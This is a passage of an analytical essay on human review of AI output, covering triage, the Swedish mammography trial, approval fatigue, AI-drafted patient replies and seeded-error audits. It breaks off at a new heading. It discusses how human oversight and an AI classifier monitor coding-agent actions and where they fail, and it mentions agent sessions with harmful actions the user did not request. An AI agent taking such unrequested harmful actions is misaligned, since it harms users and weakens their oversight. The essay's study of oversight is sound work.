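Catalini and colleagues conclude that people will have to ration verification and check samples. Martin Monperrus goes further in an essay on software and scientific publishing. He argues that people shouldn't check AI output at all, because it arrives faster than they can read it, and that machines should check it instead. That speed is a good reason not to require people to read everything, but they could still read the small part where they are most likely to find an error.

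### Triage and the drafts nobody reads

Risk-based triage gives the most review time to the items most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. Its value depends on how accurate the risk score is. In the invented example, reading the 20 highest-scoring drafts catches more errors than skimming all 120 only if those 20 contain at least 41% of the errors. A random 20 would contain about 17% on average. A score twice as good as chance would raise that to about 33%, so reviewers would still catch more errors by skimming every draft.

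A clinic can also rank drafts by the damage an error would do. A wrong insulin dose can kill within a day, while a follow-up visit a week too late usually does less harm, so an insulin plan may deserve review even if it is less likely to contain an error. The clinic could apply this kind of rule without a model, for example by sending the physician every plan for a newborn or every plan with a dangerous drug.

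Triage leaves 100 drafts a day unread, and the physician learns nothing about them unless she audits some at random. She can make time for this by cutting each of the 20 high-risk reviews from six minutes to five, which frees 20 minutes a day and lowers the expected catch only from 3.6 errors to 3.5. She can then review four unread drafts a day for five minutes each, or 200 over 50 working days. If the score works as assumed, 1.8% of the unread drafts are wrong, and she should find about three errors in the 200. If the score is no better than chance, 5% are wrong, and she should find about eight.

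Such an audit is slow to reveal problems. Even if she finds nothing in 200 drafts, the share containing an error she could detect may still be as high as 1.5%, or 1.5 errors a day. Small random samples are worse at measuring how well a reviewer performs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A sample of 100 with the same proportion of defects contains two, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors in the sample or including more of the risky items solves this, but anyone estimating the overall error rate then has to correct for the altered mix.

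### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of triage comes from breast cancer screening. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Researchers in southwest Sweden tested whether AI could select the mammograms that need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings.

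In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to look at the images unaided before displaying the marks. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests.

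*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readings |
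|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

With AI-supported screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers. The data narrowly support that, but they don't show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers.

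The higher catch rate also needs careful interpretation. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers don't fall. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out that some of the extra cancers were harmless.

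Most of the cancers were in the small group of examinations that the software scored highest. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported that examinations with a score of 10 made up 7% of the AI group and contained 208 of its 244 detected cancers. Among those scoring 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 examinations. These figures somewhat overstate the score's accuracy, since the high-scoring examinations got a second reading and the radiologists knew the scores. The score is worse at finding the cancers that radiologists miss than the ones they find. Earlier studies of the same software found only 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, in the top group.

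The researchers didn't measure the time saved, and it can't be calculated exactly from the drop in readings. Assuming 50 readings an hour, Lång and colleagues estimated that AI saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work in the interim group. They had worried that a radiologist reading alone would refer more doubtful cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. The final referral rates were nearly the same, at 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without.

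Other ways of using AI may save less work or have other drawbacks. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of published studies by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concludes that triage consistently halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second reader with AI may simply move work to the meetings that settle disagreements. A Spanish study of 31,301 women went further than the Swedish one. No human read the low-risk examinations, which were about two-thirds of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. According to France's Institut national du cancer, the workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 15%. Each recall takes staff time and worries a woman who usually turns out to be healthy.

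### Why the result may not transfer

The Swedish programme started with two radiologists per mammogram and ended with slightly more than one reading per woman. A hospital with no radiologist cannot make this saving because it has no second reading to remove. Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support may improve detection without reducing the number of readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in South Korea's programme, which uses single reading. Detection rose by 14% with AI support, from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, but a radiologist still had to read every mammogram.

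The Swedish radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less experienced readers.

Much of these radiologists' work was dismissing examinations that the software had flagged as suspicious. In the interim analysis, 2,875 examinations scored 10, and the radiologists recalled 416 of those women. A nurse who referred every woman with a score of 10 would have sent about seven times as many for further tests. In a district with few biopsy services, that would delay diagnosis for the women who do have cancer.

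Mammograms are also unusually well suited to triage. The images are standardised, the reader has one main question to answer, and a biopsy can later settle it. A care plan can be wrong in the diagnosis, the dose, the follow-up or something nobody wrote down, and a single score is unlikely to rank all these errors well. The Swedish researchers could also link their patients to a cancer registry to learn what the readers had missed. A rural clinic without such records would need random audits or its own patient follow-up to know whether the same triage was working.

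### Passing hard cases to experts

Escalation divides work by difficulty. In the standard model, which the economist Luis Garicano set out in 2000, front-line workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of experts, who specialise in rarer ones. Each question takes up an expert's time, so the number of workers an expert can support depends on how many problems those workers can solve alone.

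Suppose clinical officers check all 120 drafts in the invented example and settle 85% of them. They pass the other 18 to the physician, who spends six minutes on each, or 108 minutes in total, giving her a load of 0.9. If they settle only 70%, she gets 36 drafts, which take 216 minutes, and her load is 1.8. A modest amount of training for the clinical officers could therefore reduce her load as much as hiring a second physician. If the clinical officer also writes down what looked wrong and what she has already ruled out, the physician may need three minutes per draft instead of six.

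In Garicano's model, workers know when they are stuck. A clinical officer reading a fluent but wrong draft may not realize she needs help, and then she settles it herself. Few drafts can therefore reach the physician either because the clinical officers are skilled or because they overlook errors. Random audits of the drafts they settled would show which. The Swedish consensus meetings were also a form of escalation, but the people deciding what to escalate were specialists.

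### Remote review

In the Swedish trial, radiologists at one unit in Malmö read the images from all four screening sites, so some of the review was remote. Pooling work this way shortens waits without adding reviewers. In the textbook queue, drafts wait an average of 54 minutes when two reviewers each serve their own clinic at a load of 0.9. If the reviewers share one queue, the average wait drops to about 26 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

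If the rural physician who visits on Tuesdays worked remotely, she could also spread her four hours over the working week and review the most urgent plans within a day. That would fix the delay but not the shortage of review time, and each review might take longer if she had to phone the nurse for missing facts.

### Legal limits on a reviewer's workload

None of these methods stops a manager from giving a reviewer more work than she can do properly. US law limits workloads in cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, as in cervical smear tests. Regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 allow one person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. That is 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit covers all the laboratories where a person works, and employers must not treat it as a target. Each laboratory must also set a limit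 for each screener based on performance, and review it at least every six months.

The same regulations require a more senior reviewer to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical cases that screeners called negative, some chosen at random and others from patients at higher risk. Regulators have also adapted the ceiling to machine assistance. When a person looks only at the parts of a slide that approved imaging software selected, it counts as half a slide toward the ceiling.

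If a ceiling on AI drafts allowed six minutes per review, the physician in the invented example could sign 20 a day. The other 100 would form a visible queue instead of being signed without enough time for review. A cytology laboratory can send excess slides elsewhere, but a clinic with no other physician to call on would have to decide which drafts its own staff may act on or leave patients waiting.

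Naito proposes a ceiling on the load entering review. An institution would estimate the load of each submission from countable features, such as the number of pages and references, and impose a waiting period on submissions beyond its capacity. In his simulations, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappears if the effect on load fades within about six years. The design suits patent applications because applicants can wait or submit less. For sick patients, a waiting period is acceptable only if someone has already established who can safely wait.

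## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

A physician with enough time for every care plan will find errors only if she keeps looking for them. Software work shows most clearly why people stop. The AI company Anthropic designed Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer, to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users had to click "approve" a lot, and that over time they stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

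The habit builds gradually. Nearly all requests are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, so a user who reads the first fifty carefully will probably find nothing wrong with any of them. Each approval rewards her immediately because the agent carries on with the work, while a refusal stops the work and leaves her to decide what should happen instead. She gets the reward whether or not she has read the request, so reading comes to feel like a delay. After hundreds of approvals and two or three refusals, a request to delete a customer database appears in the same box with the same button, and she expects it to be as harmless as the rest. If the damage is discovered a week later, she may never connect it with her approval.

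A physician who signs care plans has similar incentives, since a refusal means more work for her and a longer wait for the patient.

### Watching for rare events

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI systems needed human approval, and they describe two effects. In the vigilance decrement, people become worse at detecting targets the longer they watch. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look.

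Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when British radar observers on long flights missed more German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so reminding reviewers to be careful may not help.

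In a classic study of rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in their normal work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Months later, six of them read in one sitting all 100 added cases, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed earlier, and all six found seven of them, so invisible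 tumours don't explain most of the misses. The radiologists knew the second reading was an experiment, so the comparison isn't perfect.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger increases in the evidence people wanted, a sign of possible publication bias, so the average increase may be overstated.

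Such a shift can be rational. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, whether by approving wrong items or refusing sound ones. If half the items are wrong, she should refuse an item when what she sees is more likely in a wrong item than in a sound one. If one in 100 is wrong, she should refuse only when it is at least 99 times as likely. If a missed error also does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the harm offsets the rarity, and she should be as suspicious as if half the items were wrong. But reviewers may adjust to how rare errors are without adjusting enough to how much harm they do.

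A competing explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that holds for professional work, keeping reviewers engaged may matter more than changing what they expect to find.

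The evidence that experts get worse during a session is weaker. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten, but recalls include false alarms, so this doesn't show that readers found more cancers. Kunar and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that the vigilance decrement, a decline in detection over time, may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding a cancer matters to them. For a physician reading care plans, rare errors are therefore a better-supported worry than long sessions.

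### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval fatigue in software work. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, but it never ran.

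The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI classifier judges each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

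Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, although testers who saw 50 prompts may have differed from those who saw fewer, for instance by working faster and reading less from the start.

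Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept their early catch rate of 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared what happened to files that weren't theirs. Many may have brought the habit of approving from their own work. Evans and colleagues could separate visible cancers from invisible ones because radiologists read the same cases again when cancer was common. A similar second round, in which testers expected dangerous commands, would show how many testers could recognise them.

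The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. People may be more careful with their own projects, where a deleted folder is a real loss, but they may also be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side of the experiment, so the result doesn't show how much harmless work the classifier would have stopped.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the study to support making auto mode the default for most subscribers. It reports that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent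 confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

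Even with these limits, the ranking is probably right for commands that are recognizably dangerous from their text alone. If developers were four times as careful with their own projects as the testers were, they would catch about 54%, still far below 89%. The ranking could differ when the danger depends on something only the user knows, for example that a folder named "old" holds the only copy of a client's records.

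### Which decisions to put to people

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work the agent would do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. She is better placed than the software to judge her own goals, and changing a plan is easy before the work begins. To answer a permission prompt, she must instead predict the effects of one technical command in the middle of a task, usually when nothing is wrong.

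The contrast suggests asking people to decide less often, and about matters where their knowledge could change the answer. These include goals, plans, and the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. In the clinic, the physician could decide once which common conditions the staff may treat under a standard protocol, then spend her review time on plans that depart from it.

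The 39% rejection rate shows that users have opinions about plans, but they may still miss dangerous ones. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different programming library, yet overlook a step that would expose customer data. Anthropic would have to repeat its experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan to find out whether users notice it.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

Doctors in the United States increasingly receive questions from patients through online portals, and many hospitals use AI to draft the replies. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for these drafts. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it.

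Biro and colleagues tested this filter in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician handled 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained a significant error. One draft misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

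Physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient portal messages missed two-thirds of the errors on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that between 35% and 45% of them sent each faulty draft unedited. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

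The rarity of errors is unlikely to be the main cause, because more than one draft in five contained an error. AHRQ describes another mechanism, called functional fixedness, in which clinicians are less likely to consider alternatives once an AI system suggests a plausible diagnosis. A stomach bug is a plausible reason for a child to vomit. Serious errors are presumably much rarer in real use than in this test, so the low-prevalence effect could add to the problem there.

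The experiment was small, and no real patient depended on the replies. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many of the same mistakes physicians would have made unaided. For example, a busy doctor writing without a draft might also attribute a child's vomiting to a stomach bug.

Clinicians seem less accepting of AI drafts in real practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots they used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. But editing doesn't prove that someone checked the content. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 physicians missed each error and at most nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty draft without correcting the error.

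Careful editing also takes time. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-written replies with real ones from health professionals and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians in a large rural health system. Correcting a poor draft can use up the time the AI was supposed to save, as the title of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) indicates. A doctor who is behind on her messages then has a reason to send the draft without correcting it.

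### Overridden alerts

Hospitals have had a related problem for decades with prescribing software, which alerts physicians when, for example, two drugs may interact. The physician can change the order or override the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (92%) in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that rates above 90% are not unusual and describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter.

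A physician can override an alert and still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27%). If the physicians did what they selected, they followed the software's advice in most of these overrides. But picking a reason from a menu takes a second and doesn't show that anyone monitored the patient.

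The override rate also depends heavily on the quality of the alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily. Under the old system, a physician who overrode only the insignificant alerts, about 44 per admission, and acted on the other four would have had the same override rate as one who overrode 44 at random and missed nearly all of the important ones.

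Prescribers can respond very differently to more selective alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had been prescribed such a drug before, but about 4% otherwise. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for the intermediate group (39%). This suggests that prescribers took the patient into account, although some may have renewed an old prescription without much thought.

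### Claims denied in bulk

Health insurance provides a much-cited example of approval without reading. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the US insurer Cigna used a system that flagged claims when a test or procedure did not match an accepted diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, while reading each file for one minute would have taken about 5,000.

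Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete and said the process sped up payment for routine care. Patients sued the company in a federal court in California in July 2023. In 2024 California passed a law, in force since January 2025, that allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an AI tool alone, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Requiring a doctor's signature would not by itself have changed Cigna's process, because doctors were already signing the denials.

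### Telling rubber-stamping from justified agreement

An average review time of 1.2 seconds leaves little doubt that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but most cases are harder to judge. A careless reviewer would approve most outputs, and so would a careful reviewer of a good system. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and two reviewers each refuse 2% of the sound ones. The careful reviewer catches 90% of the errors and approves 97.1% of all outputs, while the careless one catches 10% and approves 97.9%. In 1,000 decisions, they refuse about 29 and 21 outputs respectively, a difference that chance or a slightly different mix of cases could easily produce.

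Seeded errors directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Airports already use them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that many countries require a system that projects images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of real luggage. Screeners who spot a projected threat get immediate feedback, and those whose monthly score falls too low go back for training. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists similarly by inserting known cases into their normal work.

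A measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of error that someone seeded. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters and added trials containing known targets. When all the added targets were the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. A physician who meets seeded dosing errors every week may therefore get very good at finding wrong doses, and score very well, while still missing a wrong diagnosis.

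Seeding can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes errors seem more common. This helps if the seeding continues, but a catch rate measured during a month of frequent seeded errors will probably overstate how well the reviewer does afterwards. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly to limit this effect, so each radiologist saw only about eight, far too few to judge anyone individually. Even with 20 seeded errors, a physician who catches 12 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere between 36% and 81%.

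Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards answering "nothing here" was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Congratulating a reviewer on every correct approval might likewise make her less suspicious. Telling her about the seeded errors she missed avoids that problem.

Time per item can rule out a proper review but can't confirm one. Nobody can read a two-page care plan in three seconds, so a log full of three-second approvals is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Long times are ambiguous because the reviewer may have been distracted. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, when their minds were wandering, people took longer to decide that no target was present and were less accurate. A log may also count minutes when the plan was open but the physician was on the phone.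 Short times can be misleading too, since an expert may need only a few seconds for a simple repeat prescription.

Reasons for refusal show what a reviewer pays attention to. "Dose too high for a child of 12 kilograms" shows that the reviewer compared the plan with the patient, while "incomplete" could come from a glance at an empty box. It also helps to check whether refusals follow the facts of the case, as the overrides of the painkiller alerts did. But reasons cover only refused items, so a physician who writes excellent reasons for three refusals may have signed the other 117 plans without reading them.

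These measures are more informative together. If the physician misses most of the seeded errors and approves each plan in three seconds, she is probably rubber-stamping, and the remedy is fewer approvals or more protected time. If she spends five minutes on each plan and still misses most of the errors, she may be trusting the draft too much or may not know enough to see what is wrong with it.

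## Reviewers who know less than the system

A reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong will approve errors from the start, however carefully she reads. She may still be worth having, and simple arithmetic shows when.

### When review beats automatic acceptance

We can treat the reviewer as a filter on the AI's advice, which is right with probability *q*. She accepts right advice with probability *a* and wrong advice with probability *b*, so her false alarm rate is 1 − *a* and her catch rate is 1 − *b*. Accepted advice brings a gain if it is right and a loss if it is wrong. Refused advice counts as zero, because the patient gets the same care as he would without the AI.

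If the clinic accepts everything, each piece of advice is worth *q* × gain − (1 − *q*) × loss on average. With a reviewer, it is worth *q* × *a* × gain − (1 − *q*) × *b* × loss. Subtracting one from the other shows that review is better when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) × loss > *q*(1 − *a*) × gain.

The left side is the harm she prevents by stopping wrong advice, and the right side is the benefit she loses by refusing correct advice.

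Suppose *q* is 0.95, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4. In 1,000 pieces of advice, she rejects 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 right ones. Her review therefore helps only if the harm from accepting a wrong piece is more than 190 ÷ 30, or about 6.3, times the benefit from accepting a right one. A fatal insulin dose easily exceeds that ratio, but a badly timed follow-up visit may not. She still accepts 20 wrong pieces along with 760 right ones, so if the harm is more than 760 ÷ 20, or 38, times the benefit, the clinic would do better to ignore the AI.

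If *a* equals *b*, the reviewer's decisions are unrelated to whether the advice is right. She might refuse 20% of everything, which stops 10 pieces of wrong advice and 190 pieces of right advice. Both limits then become 19. If the harm from a wrong acceptance is less than 19 times the gain from a right one, the clinic should accept everything. If it is more, the clinic should stop using the AI. Her review is never the best choice, even though a log of her refusals would make her look diligent.

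Review also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4, review is justified only when the loss from a wrong acceptance is more than 33 times the gain from a correct one.

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time, which would make review less attractive if included. It also assumes that the benefit of refused advice is lost. If a refused plan goes to a physician who restores three-quarters of that benefit after a delay, each false alarm loses only a quarter as much, and the break-even ratio falls from 6.3 to about 1.6. A nurse who is poor at screening plans can therefore still be useful if she can refer the ones she refuses to a physician.

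*EduPanel* (2026) provides real figures for experts who checked an AI system that rates teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. If such a system were right 95% of the time, review would be worthwhile once the harm from a wrong acceptance was about 4.3 times the gain from a correct one. However, disagreement had little effect on the experts' own ratings. They revised 17% of them after seeing a correct output and 21% after seeing a planted error. An employer who wants to know *a* and *b* should therefore measure reviewers' final decisions rather than their opinions about the AI.

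### The heart-sound experiment

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when a good AI system starts to fail. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians.

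Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations by hand so that they were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in each block of ten were abnormal, and the researchers used a pilot study to match the blocks for difficulty. In the last block, the picture of the sound waves came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

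Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although it had just been wrong ten times in a row.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, which is a reason to keep the reviewer. The second is that they do no worse than the person would without help, which is a reason to keep the AI.

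In the first block, participants scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. They must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its right recommendations, depending on how often they corrected its one wrong one. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than unaided people. If a hospital's staff always see the AI's answer, the hospital can't tell whether they do better or worse than they would without it.

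Anyone who always followed the AI in the last block would have scored zero, so the participants' average of 58% means they overruled 58% of its wrong recommendations. That is only somewhat better than the 50% they would have scored by guessing.

The AI's advice, rather than tiredness, seems to have caused the decline. Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have played a part, but half of them also classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, and their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly. The experiment also differed from clinical practice, where a fault would probably be subtler than a collapse to zero within 40 cases and a physician could examine the patient. Experience had no detectable effect on the results, but only 11 of the physicians were experienced, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

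### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. Reviewers who have already formed a view are expected to treat the recommendation as new evidence instead of a starting point.

Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half their participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer, expecting this group to catch more errors. Deciding first did not help overall. In the last block, participants who decided first were right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. That gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. But the experiment does not support the claim that deciding first protects against a failing system.

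Participants who decided first also became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, although those answers were no less accurate. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements with the AI as a sign of their own mistakes, which was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician believes she is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should conclude that the AI is right in eight cases out of nine, so having her own opinion doesn't help her if her information about the AI is out of date.

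Results in skin diagnosis are slightly more favourable. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some decided alone and then saw the AI's suggestion, while others decided with the suggestion in view and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

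Seeing the AI first increased the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8 percentage points and was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who got explanations written by a language model. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers divided the physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 people in each, so the 19-point increase amounts to three or four physicians.

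Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may still be worthwhile because it creates a record. If a physician is right 75% of the time, she can be expected to disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time in about 30% of two-way decisions like those in the heart-sound experiment. If the AI starts getting every case wrong, the rate rises to 75%. She may blame herself for the extra disagreements, but a hospital that logs all its physicians' first answers would see disagreement rise across its staff at once. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions. They add that forming an independent view may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it makes diagnosis take longer.

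### Wrong advice from a language model

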